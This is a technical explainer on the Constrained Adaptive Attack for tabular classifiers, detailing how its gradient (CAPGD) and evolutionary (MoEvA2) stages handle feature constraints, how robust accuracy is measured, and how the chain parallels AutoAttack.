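# Combining Gradient and Evolutionary Search in the Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA)

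## Attacks on tabular classifiers and how they are measured

The Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA) tests how easily someone could fool a classifier of tabular data, meaning records with a fixed set of columns, such as loan applications, network logs or hospital admissions. It searches for adversarial examples, which are slightly changed inputs that a model classifies wrongly although it classified the originals correctly. Most research on adversarial examples has dealt with images, where an attacker can alter almost any pixel and still have an image. Changes to a table row are more restricted because its columns depend on one another and many combinations of values cannot occur. A group centred on the University of Luxembourg designed CAA to handle these restrictions. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023) described a first version. In the main study, *Constrained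 Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024), CAA runs a fast gradient attack called CAPGD and then a slower evolutionary search called MoEvA2.

Suppose an applicant requests a loan of $10,000 over 36 months at 1% interest a month, which makes the monthly instalment $332.14. The credit file lists 20 accounts, 9 of them open. A model predicts that the applicant will not repay, so the lender rejects the application. If the applicant requests $9,500 instead, the instalment falls to $315.54 and the prediction flips with everything else unchanged, and anyone could file that application. The prediction might also flip if the number of open accounts rose from 9 to 21, but no real application could have 21 open accounts out of 20, and a lender's input checks could reject the row before the model scored it.

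Even the smaller loan is possible only because the instalment changed too. If the attacker had lowered the amount but left the instalment at $332.14, the record would have been inconsistent. CAA counts a changed record as a success only if it is valid, meaning it satisfies every rule that holds for real records.

### The attacker's problem

Write x for the original record as a list of d numbers, y for its correct class, and h_c(x) for the score that the model gives to class c. The model's prediction is the class with the highest score. Write Ω for the feature constraints, the rules a record must obey to be possible. The attacker looks for a change δ that meets these conditions together:

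‖δ‖ ≤ ε

x + δ ⊨ Ω (the changed record satisfies the constraints)

argmax_c h_c(x + δ) ≠ y (the model picks a wrong class)

The bars denote a distance. CAA studies mostly use the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The perturbation limit ε is the largest distance the tester allows.

Attacks on images need only the first and last conditions, plus a trivial range for each pixel. A small ε is meant to keep the image looking the same to a person, so that the original label still holds. Tabular attacks also assume that the changed record still belongs to class y, as Simonetto and colleagues state explicitly in the 2023 preprint. This assumption may not hold for loans. Someone who borrows $500 less may be a slightly better risk, and the flipped prediction could sometimes be correct. A tight limit makes the assumption plausible, but the procedure does not check it.

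*Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) formulates the same problem as finding the smallest L2 change that satisfies the constraints and flips the label. The two versions are easy to convert, because an attacker can flip a record's label within ε exactly when the smallest such change is no larger than ε.

The 2023 preprint defines ten scenarios that differ in the attacker's access to the model, its training data and the domain rules. The full form of CAA assumes the worst scenario for the defender, in which the attacker can read the model's gradients and knows Ω.

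### Turning rules into penalties

The CAA papers use a constraint language that Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021) designed in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, after surveying the rules used in earlier work. The language covers four kinds of constraint. The examples come mostly from LCLD, a credit-scoring dataset built from the loan records of the company Lending Club.

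- Immutability fixes the features that an attacker cannot change. LCLD has 19 of them, all under the lender's control.
- Boundaries give each feature a lowest and a highest value. For LCLD these are the extremes in the training data, so a value above the highest or below the lowest seen there counts as invalid even if a real loan could have it.
- Type says whether a feature is continuous, discrete or categorical.
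- Feature relationships tie columns together. In LCLD the instalment I must equal L·R(1 + R)^T / ((1 + R)^T − 1), where L is the loan amount, R the interest rate and T the term.

A relationship can use constants, current feature values, the four arithmetic operations and the usual comparisons. Smaller rules can be combined with "and" or "or". A relationship can also refer to a feature's value in the original record, which is necessary for rules such as "the attacker cannot reduce the number of connections" in network traffic.

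A yes-or-no rule doesn't show a search how close a record is to obeying it, so each rule becomes a penalty that is zero when the record obeys the rule and grows as the record moves away from obeying it. An equation a = b becomes |a − b|. An inequality a ≤ b becomes max(0, a − b), and a strict inequality adds a tiny constant to the difference. When two rules are joined by "and", their penalties are added; when they are joined by "or", the smaller penalty is used. In the main study, Simonetto and colleagues work through a rule from LCLD, which requires the term to be 36 or 60 months and open accounts not to exceed total accounts.

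ω = (term = 36 ∨ term = 60) ∧ (open_acc ≤ total_acc)

penalty(x, ω) = min(|term − 36|, |term − 60|) + max(0, open_acc − total_acc)

The invented applicant, with 36 months and 9 open accounts out of 20, has a penalty of 0. Raising the open accounts to 21 gives 0 + 1 = 1. A term of 40 months with 22 open accounts gives 4 + 2 = 6. (The paper's appendix at one point prints the inequality as min(0, a − b). Its own table and worked formula have max, which is the correct version.)

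CAPGD subtracts the summed penalties from the quantity it maximises, and MoEvA2 treats them as one of the quantities to minimise. The "or" in this rule suggests why one method may not be enough. As the term increases from 36 to 60 months, the penalty rises to 12 at 48 and then falls back to zero. Below 48, the slope of the penalty leads back to 36, so a gradient attack will reach 60 only if something else moves the term past 48.

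A low penalty does not guarantee that a result is valid, so after an attack, CAA checks each result against the three conditions above and discards any that fails one.

### What the accuracy figures mean

Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked records in the tested class that the model classifies correctly. CAA studies attack only the class an attacker would want to escape, such as bad loans or phishing addresses, so their clean accuracy is what statisticians call recall. It can differ a good deal from accuracy over both classes. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) is a benchmark that applies CAA to more than 200 tabular models. Its standard TabTransformer network for LCLD has a clean accuracy of 69.5% but an accuracy of 63.3% over both classes, and only 31.4% of the loans it flags are bad.

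Robust accuracy is the share of the tested class that the model still classifies correctly after an attack. Records that the model misclassified before the attack are not attacked and still count as errors. When an attack returns an invalid record, the scorer restores the original and counts it as correctly classified, so invalid records don't lower robust accuracy. CAA reduces the same LCLD network's robust accuracy to 7.9%. Of every 1,000 bad loans, the model correctly classifies 695 before the attack and 79 after it, which means CAA found valid adversarial examples for 616 of the 695 it attacked, or 89%.

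Worst-case robust accuracy is what would remain if an attacker found every valid adversarial example that exists within ε. This is the figure a defender wants, and an attack can only approach it from above. Each success is a specific record that anyone can check against the constraints, the limit and the model, so a success proves a weakness. A failure proves nothing, since a valid adversarial example may exist that the search missed. All the errors run in one direction:

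worst-case robust accuracy ≤ robust accuracy under any attack ≤ clean accuracy

A weak attack can make a model look much more robust than it is. In *TabularBench*, an attack that ignores the constraints leaves the LCLD network's accuracy at 69.5%, the same as its clean accuracy, so a tester who ran only that attack might have called the model robust. CAA can also mislead if its search is too short. Simonetto and colleagues attacked a network called RLN on botnet data and measured a robust accuracy of 94.0% with the normal 100 generations of search, but 0.0% for the same model with 1,000 generations.

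The margins of error on these figures do not cover this gap. The main study runs each attack with five random seeds and reports the mean with a 95% confidence interval, which for RLN on the botnet data was 94.0 ± 0.2. That interval describes how much the result varies between runs of the attack, and does not account for vulnerable examples that every run misses. If an attack succeeds on an example with only one of the five seeds, the example is still vulnerable, so counting it as a failure of the model would give a tighter bound on the worst case than the mean does.

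The argument also depends on Ω. If the tester leaves out a rule, some of the records counted as successes will be impossible, and the measured figure may fall below the true worst case.

### Datasets, models and protocol

The main study uses four public datasets whose columns have known relationships.

| Dataset | Task | Class attacked (share of data) | Records | Features | Relationship constraints |
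|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL | Detect phishing addresses | Phishing (50%) | 11,430 | 63 | 14 |
| LCLD | Score credit risk | "Rejected" loans (20%) | 1,220,092 | 28 | 10 |
| CTU | Detect botnet traffic | Botnet (0.7%) | 198,128 | 756 | 360 |
| WIDS | Predict survival in intensive care | Patients who died (8.6%) | 91,713 | 186 | 30 |

LCLD holds only loans that Lending Club granted, and its "rejected" class consists of those later written off as unpaid. An attack on LCLD therefore makes a loan that went bad look like one that the borrower would repay. The appendix also gives LCLD 47 input features after one-hot encoding, which gives each category its own yes-or-no column; the 28 listed here presumably counts columns before that step. The main table in *TabularBench* has 9 constraints for LCLD and 31 for WIDS, but its appendix has 10 and 30. The main study classifies all 360 CTU constraints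 as linear, but the 2021 paper counted 34 of them as non-linear, apparently the rules that cap bytes divided by packets at 1,500.

On each dataset the authors train five neural networks, all taken from a survey of deep learning for tables:

- TabTransformer uses self-attention, the mechanism behind language models, to represent each categorical feature in the context of the others.
- RLN (Regularization Learning Networks) learns how strongly to restrain its individual weights, which leaves a very sparse network.
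- VIME (Value Imputation and Mask Estimation) first learns from the records without labels and then from a mixture of labelled and unlabelled ones.
- STG (Stochastic Gates) learns which features to use by opening and closing random gates on its inputs.
- TabNet passes a record through a sequence of small networks and uses attention to choose the features for each step.

When not under attack, the five models perform about as well as XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees. *TabularBench* reports AUCs between 0.709 and 0.722 for the five on LCLD, and 0.723 for XGBoost. AUC here is the chance that a model ranks a random bad loan as riskier than a random good one.

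Four datasets and five architectures make 20 settings. In each, the attack starts only from records in the critical class that the model already classifies correctly. Testing one class suits the security question, since a fraudster has no reason to turn an approval into a refusal, but it also gives a perfect score to a model that puts every record in the critical class. In *TabularBench*, a TabNet network for WIDS, trained with added synthetic data, had 100% clean accuracy and 100% robust accuracy while being right about only 9% of all patients. Robust accuracy therefore needs to be read alongside precision or overall accuracy.

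The perturbation limit is 0.5 in L2 norm for all four datasets. Simonetto and colleagues chose L2 because it can handle numerical and categorical features together, and they note that nobody had tested other measures of how noticeable a change is against human judgement. How much change the limit allows depends on how the features are scaled. In the 2021 framework every feature runs from 0 to 1, and the largest possible distance is the square root of the number of features, about 6.9 for LCLD (loans) and 27.5 for CTU (botnet traffic). On that scale, 0.5 is 7% of the maximum for LCLD and under 2% for CTU. An attacker could move one numerical feature across half its range, or many features by a little, but could not switch a loan from 36 to 60 months, because that change alone has length 1. The 2021 experiments set the limit at 0.2 for LCLD and 4 for CTU, so if the scaling stayed the same,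 the new limit is looser for LCLD and eight times tighter for CTU.

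## The two attacks being combined: CAPGD and MoEvA2

CAPGD (Constrained Adaptive Projected Gradient Descent) and MoEvA2 (Multi-Objective Evolutionary Adversarial Attack) use the same penalties but search differently. CAPGD follows the model's gradients for a few steps. MoEvA2 needs only the model's output probabilities, and it tries thousands of altered versions of each original record.

### How CAPGD works

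CAPGD is based on projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack on image classifiers. PGD computes the gradient of the classification loss, a number that grows as the model does worse on the correct answer. The gradient gives how fast the loss changes when each feature rises slightly. PGD moves the record a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest, moves it back to within ε of the original if it has gone further, and repeats.

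In 2021 Simonetto and colleagues adapted PGD to tabular data by subtracting the constraint penalties from the loss. They called the result CPGD, and CAPGD keeps its formula:

L(x) = ℓ(h(x), y) − Σ penalty(x, ω), summed over every rule ω in Ω

Here ℓ is the classification loss. TabularBench's *Attacks* documentation page lists cross-entropy as the default, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct class. It is 0.22 when that probability is 80%, 0.69 at 50% and 2.30 at 10%.

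The sum has no weights, so as printed, each rule's penalty is measured in that rule's own units. If an attacker cuts the invented applicant's loan from $10,000 to $9,500 and leaves the instalment alone, the instalment is $16.60 too high and the penalty is 16.6. Lowering the probability of the correct class from 50% to 1% raises the loss by only 3.9. Unless the code rescales the penalties, one broken equation can outweigh any gain against the model.

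Each iteration of CAPGD makes two calculations:

z(k+1) = P( x(k) + η(k) · ∇L(x(k)) )

x(k+1) = R( P( x(k) + α · (z(k+1) − x(k)) + (1 − α) · (x(k) − x(k−1)) ) )

In these formulas, x(k) is the record after k iterations, ∇L is the gradient of L, and η(k) is the step size. P is the projection, which shrinks any change longer than ε to length ε. R is a repair operator.

The first line proposes an ordinary PGD move. The second blends it with the previous move. This blending, called momentum, helps the attack continue through small dips in the loss. With the default α = 0.75, the attack adds three quarters of the proposed move to a quarter of the previous one. In the 2023 preprint, Simonetto and colleagues also scale the gradient to length 1, so that η is the distance of the move, and set it to zero for every feature that the attacker cannot change. The formula in the main study omits the scaling.

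**Step size.** The first step is 2ε, or 1.0 at the usual limit, which is long enough to cross the whole allowed region. At fixed checkpoints CAPGD decides whether to halve it, following a rule that Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020 for attacks on images. It halves the step if fewer than 75% of the moves since the last checkpoint raised L, or if the best L has not improved since then and the step was not already cut. (The text of the main study says "at least" 75%, but its formula has "fewer than", which is the version that makes sense.)

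With ten iterations, the published formula puts checkpoints after iterations 3, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. They are so close together that a single move that fails to raise L is enough to make the attack halve its step. If it does so at every checkpoint, the last iteration uses a step of about 0.03. According to the 2023 preprint, the attack also returns to its best point so far after each halving, but the algorithm printed in the main study does not include this.

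**Repair.** Gradient steps can bring the two sides of an equation close together but almost never make them exactly equal. For a rule of the form "feature = formula", R computes the formula and overwrites the feature. If a step has lowered the loan to $9,500 and moved the instalment to $320, R sets the instalment to $315.54. It also restores bounds, fixed features and feature types. The 2023 version rounds whole-number features back towards their original values so rounding cannot push them out of bounds.

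R cannot repair inequalities, or equations with several features on each side. It also acts after the projection, so the repaired record may lie slightly beyond ε. The next iteration corrects this, except after the final repair. TabularBench's "eps_margin" setting apparently makes the attack use a slightly smaller limit to leave room for the last repair.

CAPGD runs once from the original record and once from a random point within ε of it. Simonetto and colleagues added the random start because an attack that always starts from the original record can get stuck near a local peak of L where every record is invalid.

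### The point that CAPGD returns

CAPGD returns the visited point with the highest L. For a two-class model and without penalties, this is the point where the correct class has the lowest probability, so if the model misclassifies any visited point, it misclassifies the returned point.

This argument fails when L includes penalties. Suppose the attack passes through a valid adversarial example for which the model gives the correct class a probability of 40%, so its L is 0.92. A later step reaches an invalid record for which that probability is 10% and the penalty is 0.5, so its L is 2.30 − 0.50 = 1.80. CAPGD returns the invalid record because its L is higher. The final check rejects that record, and the original counts as a survivor even though the attack had already found a valid adversarial example for it.

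This possibility is an inference from the printed algorithm, which compares values of L and does not test validity inside its loop. The code may differ. The TabularBench documentation describes the constraints as an object "to be checked successively", but it does not specify whether CAPGD saves valid adversarial examples found during the search. It does list a repair step after the final iteration, which would fix some records whose only violation was an equation that did not hold exactly. A valid example could also be lost between the two starts if the code keeps whichever run ended with the higher L.

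A tester can find out whether CAPGD passed through a valid adversarial example by checking every intermediate record against the constraints, the perturbation limit and the model. Each original has only about 20 intermediate records, so the check takes little compute. Any original that survived the attack but has a valid adversarial example on its path should be counted as broken. The main study named the lack of constraint checks between iterations as a likely weakness of CPGD. CAPGD addresses this by repairing the record at each iteration and adding a second start, but neither change tests whether a record is valid.

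### Which parts of CAPGD matter

Simonetto and colleagues removed the components one at a time and measured robust accuracy again to see what each contributes. The table gives six of the 20 settings. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Setting | Clean accuracy | Full CAPGD | No repair at each iteration | No start from the original | No random start | No adaptive step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
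| URL, TabTransformer | 93.6 | 10.9 | 10.9 | 11.8 | 12.6 | 34.6 |
| LCLD, TabTransformer | 69.5 | 27.1 | 38.3 | 38.0 | 38.0 | 44.4 |
| LCLD, VIME | 67.0 | 2.6 | 17.9 | 7.1 | 7.3 | 3.6 |
| LCLD, TabNet | 67.4 | 6.3 | 30.4 | 33.1 | 10.8 | 7.3 |
| WIDS, TabNet | 79.7 | 10.2 | 10.1 | 20.7 | 17.5 | 42.3 |
| CTU, TabNet | 96.1 | 96.1 | 96.1 | 96.1 | 96.1 | 96.1 |

Repair at each iteration helps only on LCLD, the loan data. This fits the datasets' rules, since LCLD has several equations with a single feature on one side, whereas the phishing rules in URL are inequalities and if-then conditions, which R cannot repair. The adaptive step matters most on URL and WIDS, and adds about one point for most of the loan networks. No experiment removed only momentum, so its contribution is unknown.

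Without its random start, CAPGD gives the same results for every seed, because everything else in it is deterministic. Simonetto and colleagues pooled the records that each variant broke over five seeds and compared the pools. Of the records broken by the full attack or the variant without a random start, that variant broke 87%. The same figure for the variant that doesn't start from the original was 98%, presumably because five seeds gave it five different random starts. Increasing the number of random starts from TabularBench's default of one therefore looks like a way to strengthen CAPGD with little extra computation.

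### How much CAPGD improved on CPGD

The main study reports that CAPGD lowers accuracy by up to 81 points more than earlier gradient attacks. A workshop paper on CAPGD alone, *Towards Adaptive Attacks on Constrained Tabular Machine Learning*, gives the same figure. The figure comes from the TabTransformer network for URL, where robust accuracy was 91.9% under CPGD and 10.9% under CAPGD. Over all settings, CAPGD broke 6,597 records that neither CPGD nor a third gradient attack, LowProFool, could break. It also broke all 132 records that CPGD broke and all 3 that LowProFool broke.

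The CPGD in that comparison may have been unusually weak. CPGD reduces its step on a fixed schedule:

η(k) = ε × 10^−(1 + ⌊k / ⌊K/7⌋⌋)

K is the number of iterations and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Over 1,000 iterations, the default in the 2021 paper, the schedule allows 142 steps of length ε/10 before it first cuts the step size. In the main study, every gradient attack except LowProFool ran for ten iterations. ⌊K/7⌋ is then 1, so the step size shrinks tenfold at every iteration, from 0.05 to 0.005 to 0.0005 and so on. If each gradient has length 1, the steps add up to less than 0.056, about a ninth of the permitted distance, so CPGD could hardly move apart from whatever the repair operator changes.

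Earlier results also suggest that CPGD can do much better. Simonetto and colleagues compared the same two attacks in the 2023 preprint, also with ten iterations and ε = 0.5. These are the robust accuracies from both papers for the settings they share, except CTU, where neither attack succeeded.

| Setting | CPGD, 2023 | CAPGD, 2023 | CPGD, 2024 | CAPGD, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL, TabTransformer | 21.8 | 19.3 | 91.9 | 10.9 |
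| URL, RLN | 21.7 | 26.6 | 92.8 | 12.6 |
| URL, VIME | 54.7 | 58.2 | 90.7 | 56.3 |
| LCLD, TabTransformer | 58.4 | 47.7 | 69.5 | 27.1 |
| LCLD, RLN | 1.9 | 26.5 | 68.3 | 0.2 |
| LCLD, VIME | 13.7 | 36.9 | 67.0 | 2.6 |

In 2023 the older attack was stronger in four of these six settings. The preprint gives the same step schedule, but steps that add up to 0.056 could hardly have produced its CPGD scores, so the code used to get them probably did not follow that schedule. Neither paper explains the change.

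CAPGD itself improved between the two versions. The 2023 attack used a single start, and the 2024 attack has a second start and a better repair operator. Compared with the 2023 CPGD scores, the 2024 CAPGD is stronger in five of the six settings, by 2 to 31 points, and slightly weaker in the sixth. This is a real improvement, but much smaller than 81 points. The loan networks have slightly different clean accuracies in the two papers, so they may not be the same models.

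### How MoEvA2 works

Simonetto and colleagues introduced MoEvA2 in the same 2021 paper as CPGD. It scores every altered record x on three objectives and tries to make each as small as possible:

g1(x) = h(x), the probability that the model gives to the class the attacker wants to escape

g2(x) = ‖x − x0‖, the distance from the original record x0

g3(x) = Σ penalty(x, ω), the total constraint violation

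An attack succeeds when g1 is below the model's decision threshold, g2 is at most ε and g3 is zero. With more than two classes, g1 is the probability of the correct class, or one minus the probability of the target class if the attacker wants a particular wrong class.

MoEvA2 compares candidates by dominance. Candidate A dominates candidate B if A is at least as good on all three scores and better on at least one. The scores are never added together, so one can be a probability while another may be in dollars. A candidate with a probability of 0.6, a distance of 0.2 and no penalty dominates one with 0.7, 0.3 and a penalty of 1. It does not dominate a candidate with 0.3, 0.4 and no penalty, which is further from the original but closer to fooling the model, so the search can keep both.

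MoEvA2 uses R-NSGA-III, a genetic algorithm for problems with several objectives. Each candidate is a complete record, represented as a list of feature values, and the search runs separately for each original record.

1. **Start.** MoEvA2 fills the population with copies of the original record. In preliminary trials this worked better than random records, because the original already satisfies every constraint.
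2. **Crossover.** It picks pairs of parents, cuts both lists of features at the same two places and swaps the middle parts. The children contain only values that one of their parents had. (The main text of the paper describes choosing parents by small contests over dominance, but the appendix describes choosing them at random.)
3. **Mutation.** It changes the children's features at random, using a distribution called polynomial mutation that favours small changes. Mutation leaves fixed features alone and keeps values within their bounds.
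4. **Survival.** It merges the children with the current population and sorts everyone into layers. The first layer holds the candidates that no other candidate dominates, the second holds those that only the first layer dominates, and so on. Whole layers pass into the next generation until one no longer fits. From that layer the algorithm picks candidates that are spread out across the three objectives.

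After the last generation, MoEvA2 returns the whole population with its scores, so the tester has about 200 candidates to check for each original input, whereas CAPGD returns one.

Crossover preserves a rule only if all the features in it come from the same parent. One parent might be the $9,500 loan with an instalment of $315.54, and the other might be the $10,000 loan with an instalment of $332.14. If a cut falls between the loan amount and instalment columns, a child can inherit the smaller loan with the larger instalment, which is impossible. The correct instalment must then arise by chance through mutation.

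Selection by dominance also keeps candidates that the model still classifies correctly. The unchanged record has zero distance and zero penalty, so no altered record can dominate it. Candidates close to it are nearly as hard to displace. These records take up part of the population, and a long search can even lose valid adversarial examples that it had already found.

By default MoEvA2 runs for 100 generations with 100 offspring in each. The model has to score every new child, so a single record takes

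100 generations × 100 offspring = 10,000 queries.

MoEvA2 makes about 10,000 predictions per record, plus at most about 200 to score the starting population, so testing 1,000 records takes about ten million predictions. CAPGD computes about 20 gradients per record, ten from each of its two starting points.

### What the 2021 experiments found

In their 2021 paper, Simonetto and colleagues tested MoEvA2 on two plain neural networks with three hidden layers, one for loans (LCLD) and one for botnet traffic (CTU). They compared it with ordinary PGD, PGD followed by a mathematical solver, and CPGD. The figures are percentages of the original records.

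| Network | Attack | Found a valid record within ε | Fooled the model, ignoring the constraints | Found a valid adversarial example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD | PGD | 0.00 | 22.20 | 0.00 |
| LCLD | PGD with solver | 2.43 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| LCLD | CPGD | 61.68 | 22.03 | 9.85 |
| LCLD | MoEvA2 | 100.00 | 99.90 | 97.48 |
| CTU | PGD | 0.00 | 100.00 | 0.00 |
| CTU | PGD with solver | 100.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
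| CTU | CPGD | 0.00 | 17.57 | 0.00 |
| CTU | MoEvA2 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |

On the botnet data, PGD fooled the network with every record, but none of the results was possible traffic. CPGD did somewhat better on the loan data, but it seldom both obeyed the rules and fooled the model. If these two outcomes, with rates of 61.68% and 22.03%, had been independent, they would have occurred together for about 13.6% of records. The actual rate was 9.85%, which suggests that the two aims conflicted.

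Increasing CPGD's iterations from 500 to 2,000 raised its success rate on loans only from 8.88% to 10.75%, and the rate on botnet traffic (CTU) stayed at zero. Simonetto and colleagues attribute the failure on CTU to its 360 constraints. Each constraint adds a term to the loss, and the gradients of those terms point in different and sometimes opposite directions.

MoEvA2 needed many generations on the same data. Its success rate on CTU was 12.92% after 100 generations, 99.48% after 500 and 100% (the figure in the table) after 1,000. On loans, it reached 95.45% after only 50. The CTU experiment also used a perturbation limit of 4 instead of 0.5, so the 100% reported in 2021 is a poor guide to how MoEvA2 performs at today's defaults.

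The solver's failure in the 2021 paper is evidence against only one combination of attack, solver and rules. The solver took each record that PGD had produced and searched for a valid record nearby. Either it found none within ε, or the model classified the valid record correctly again. The paper concluded that constraints have to be part of the search from the beginning. However, correcting a record afterwards can evidently work. *CaFA* (2025) also runs a gradient attack first and then moves the result onto the constraints, and it reports higher success rates with valid records than earlier attacks on three datasets and two architectures. Its gradient stage, TabPGD, is designed for tables, and its constraints are mined from the data.

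MoEvA2 also works on models without gradients. Against random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, it found valid adversarial examples for 41.51% of loans, 39.30% of malware files, 31.89% of phishing addresses and 5.41% of botnet records. An older attack that ignored the constraints succeeded on 8.50% of the phishing addresses and none of the loans, malware files or botnet records.

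Simonetto and colleagues also tested CPGD and MoEvA2 on rules that change abruptly. They paired important features and added a yes-or-no column for each pair, recording whether exactly one of the two was at or above its average. A valid record had to keep that column correct. On loans, CPGD's success rate fell from 9.85% to zero, and MoEvA2's fell from 97.48% to 80.43%. On botnet traffic, MoEvA2's success rate fell from 100% to zero. Searching without gradients gave MoEvA2 an advantage on the loans, but difficult rules could still make it fail.

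### Settings side by side

| | CAPGD | MoEvA2 |
|---|---|---|
| Needs from the model | Gradients | Output probabilities |
| Goal | One sum, loss minus penalties | Three separate scores |
| Starting points | The original and one random point | About 200 copies of the original |
| Default length | 10 iterations from each start | 100 generations of 100 offspring |
| Work per record | About 20 gradients | About 10,000 predictions |
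| Other defaults | First step 2ε, α = 0.75, halving threshold 75% | Population of 200 (203 in TabularBench) |
| Output | One record | The final population |
| Time per setting in the main study | 1 to 9 seconds | 48 to 165 seconds |

A tester using CAPGD must set the norm, the maximum size of the perturbation and the number of iterations. The main study nevertheless calls the attack parameter-free, meaning that only the last of these has to be chosen. The CAPGD class in TabularBench defaults to the L∞ norm, which measures only the largest change to any one feature, and a limit of 8/255, or about 0.031. Both defaults are customary for images. The class that runs the whole of CAA has the same defaults, and anyone repeating the CAA experiments has to change them to L2 and 0.5.

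### Where each attack fails

In the main study, CAPGD found no successful adversarial examples on CTU for any of the five architectures. On the same data, MoEvA2 succeeded on every botnet record that TabNet had classified correctly, and reduced VIME's accuracy from 95.1% to 40.8%. CAPGD was stronger on other data. It reduced VIME's robust accuracy on the loan data to 2.6%, compared with 24.1% for MoEvA2, and outperformed MoEvA2 against all five architectures on WIDS, the intensive-care data.

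The 2023 preprint gives a clue to the cause. Simonetto and colleagues ran each attack on the TabTransformer network and counted how often the results obeyed each of nine rules for LCLD.

| Rule | CPGD | CAPGD | MoEvA2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, inequalities joined by "and" | 96.0% | 95.3% | 97.5% |
| 2, inequality | 99.0% | 100% | 100% |
| 3, inequality | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4, value from a fixed list | 100% | 100% | 100% |
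| 5, equation | 100% | 100% | 31.7% |
| 6, equation | 100% | 100% | 8.2% |
| 7 to 9, equations | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The gradient attacks always satisfy all five equations because the repair operator sets the correct values. MoEvA2 must find these values through random changes, and it mostly fails on two of the equations. The other three may involve features that the attacker cannot change, in which case they hold from the start.

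These percentages cannot describe the final scored records. In the same setting, MoEvA2 lowered accuracy from 70.6% to 15.0%, so it found valid adversarial examples for 79% of the records it attacked. That would be impossible if only 8.2% of its final results obeyed rule 6. The table may count every candidate in the last population, or it may show the results before the repair step that the preprint lists for all its attacks. In either case, the search seldom satisfies an exact equation by itself.

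Equations don't explain why CAPGD does better than MoEvA2 on WIDS, where all 30 relationship rules are linear and repair makes no difference. The number of features is a more likely reason. A gradient gives the useful direction for all 186 features at once, whereas random mutation needs many generations to find helpful combinations.

CAPGD depends on that direction being useful. On CTU, the penalties pull it in conflicting directions, and two of the rules require sums over dozens of features to match, which repair cannot achieve. CAPGD also follows only two paths, so it can stop at a local peak or, if the inference about its return value is right, pass through a valid adversarial example without returning it. MoEvA2 keeps many partial solutions at once and can cross regions where the combined loss falls. The two attacks therefore fail for largely different reasons, so each could plausibly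 succeed on records where the other fails.

CAPGD and MoEvA2 fail for some of the same reasons. Both use the same penalties and search for changes close to one original record, and both have difficulty reaching a valid adversarial example that needs exact, simultaneous changes to dozens of features. On CTU, the TabTransformer and STG networks kept their full clean accuracy of 95.3% against each attack.

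## Running the two attacks in sequence, after the example of AutoAttack

CAPGD and MoEvA2 fail on partly different records, so a tester learns more by running both and counting a record as broken if either attack succeeds. Researchers who test image classifiers have worked this way since 2020, when AutoAttack combined four attacks into a standard test. CAA applies the same idea to tabular data, using two attacks and a validity check.

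### How AutoAttack works

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, designed AutoAttack because so many published defences had turned out to be weak. The inventors of a defence often tested it with a single attack and unsuitable settings, and somebody else broke it later. Croce and Hein wanted a test with nothing to tune, so that the result would not depend on who ran it. AutoAttack runs these four attacks with the same settings on every model:

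- APGD-CE is the adaptive gradient attack from which CAPGD takes its step-size rule. It tries to raise the cross-entropy loss over 100 iterations.
- APGD-T makes the same kind of search with a different loss. It aims in turn at each of the nine wrong classes that the model scores highest.
- FAB-T looks for the smallest change that flips the prediction, also with nine target classes. The other attacks accept any change within ε.
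- Square Attack uses no gradients. It alters random square patches of the image, keeps the alterations that help, and stops after 5,000 queries to the model.

APGD-T has its own loss because cross-entropy can stop working. When a model gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a model's raw scores by a large constant is enough to cause this, although it changes none of the predictions. Croce and Hein therefore proposed a loss that such rescaling cannot affect, the Difference of Logits Ratio:

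DLR(x, y) = −(z_y − max z_i) / (z_(1) − z_(3))

Here z_i is the raw score for class i, z_(1) and z_(3) are the highest and third-highest scores, and the maximum is taken over the wrong classes. Multiplying every score by the same positive constant leaves the fraction unchanged, because the top and bottom scale equally. AutoAttack uses a variant of this formula to push the model's prediction toward one chosen class.

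The choice of loss made a large difference for one network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The network's clean accuracy was 81.3%. APGD-CE lowered it only to 79.7%, but APGD-T lowered it to 41.2%.

Croce and Hein give two reasons for combining attacks that work differently. Any one attack may fail badly on some model, but in their tests at least one of the four always worked well. Attacks with similar success rates can also succeed on different images, so together they break more images than the best one does alone. Both effects appear in the results for another CIFAR-10 network, which had a clean accuracy of 79.3%. FAB-T broke no images. APGD-CE left a robust accuracy of 40.0%, APGD-T 32.3% and Square Attack 20.4%, while the four together left 18.5%. The robust accuracy originally reported for this defence was 52.4%.

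AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of its four attacks finds an adversarial example. In the standard version, the attacks run in a fixed order, and each one receives only the images that the earlier attacks failed to break. This doesn't change which images count as broken, but it saves a lot of computation on models that are easy to fool.

*Less is More?* (Melis, Scionis and colleagues, 2025) measured what each stage contributes, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. On a network trained on adversarial examples, the two gradient attacks APGD-CE and APGD-T reached a success rate of 32.2%. Adding FAB-T and Square Attack did not improve this rate, and it raised the average number of model evaluations per image from 1,440 to 6,683. But on a network whose defence works by making gradients uninformative, Square Attack raised the success rate from 75.6% to 86.5%. The whole sequence needed only 1,818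 evaluations per image on average, because fewer images reached the later stages.

### What CAA shares with AutoAttack

Simonetto and colleagues make the connection to AutoAttack more openly in their code than in their papers. In TabularBench, the class that runs CAA is called ConstrainedAutoAttack, and the only documented value of its "version" setting is "standard". Its default number of classes is ten, as in CIFAR-10, although according to the documentation it handles only two for now. In the main study, they credit Croce and Hein with the step-size rule and, like them, recommend their own attack as the "minimal test" for any new defence. However, they do not mention AutoAttack when they introduce the chain. They justify combining the tabular attacks by their different strengths, since gradient attacks are faster and search attacks succeed more often.

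| | AutoAttack | CAA |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that use gradients | APGD-CE, APGD-T, FAB-T | CAPGD |
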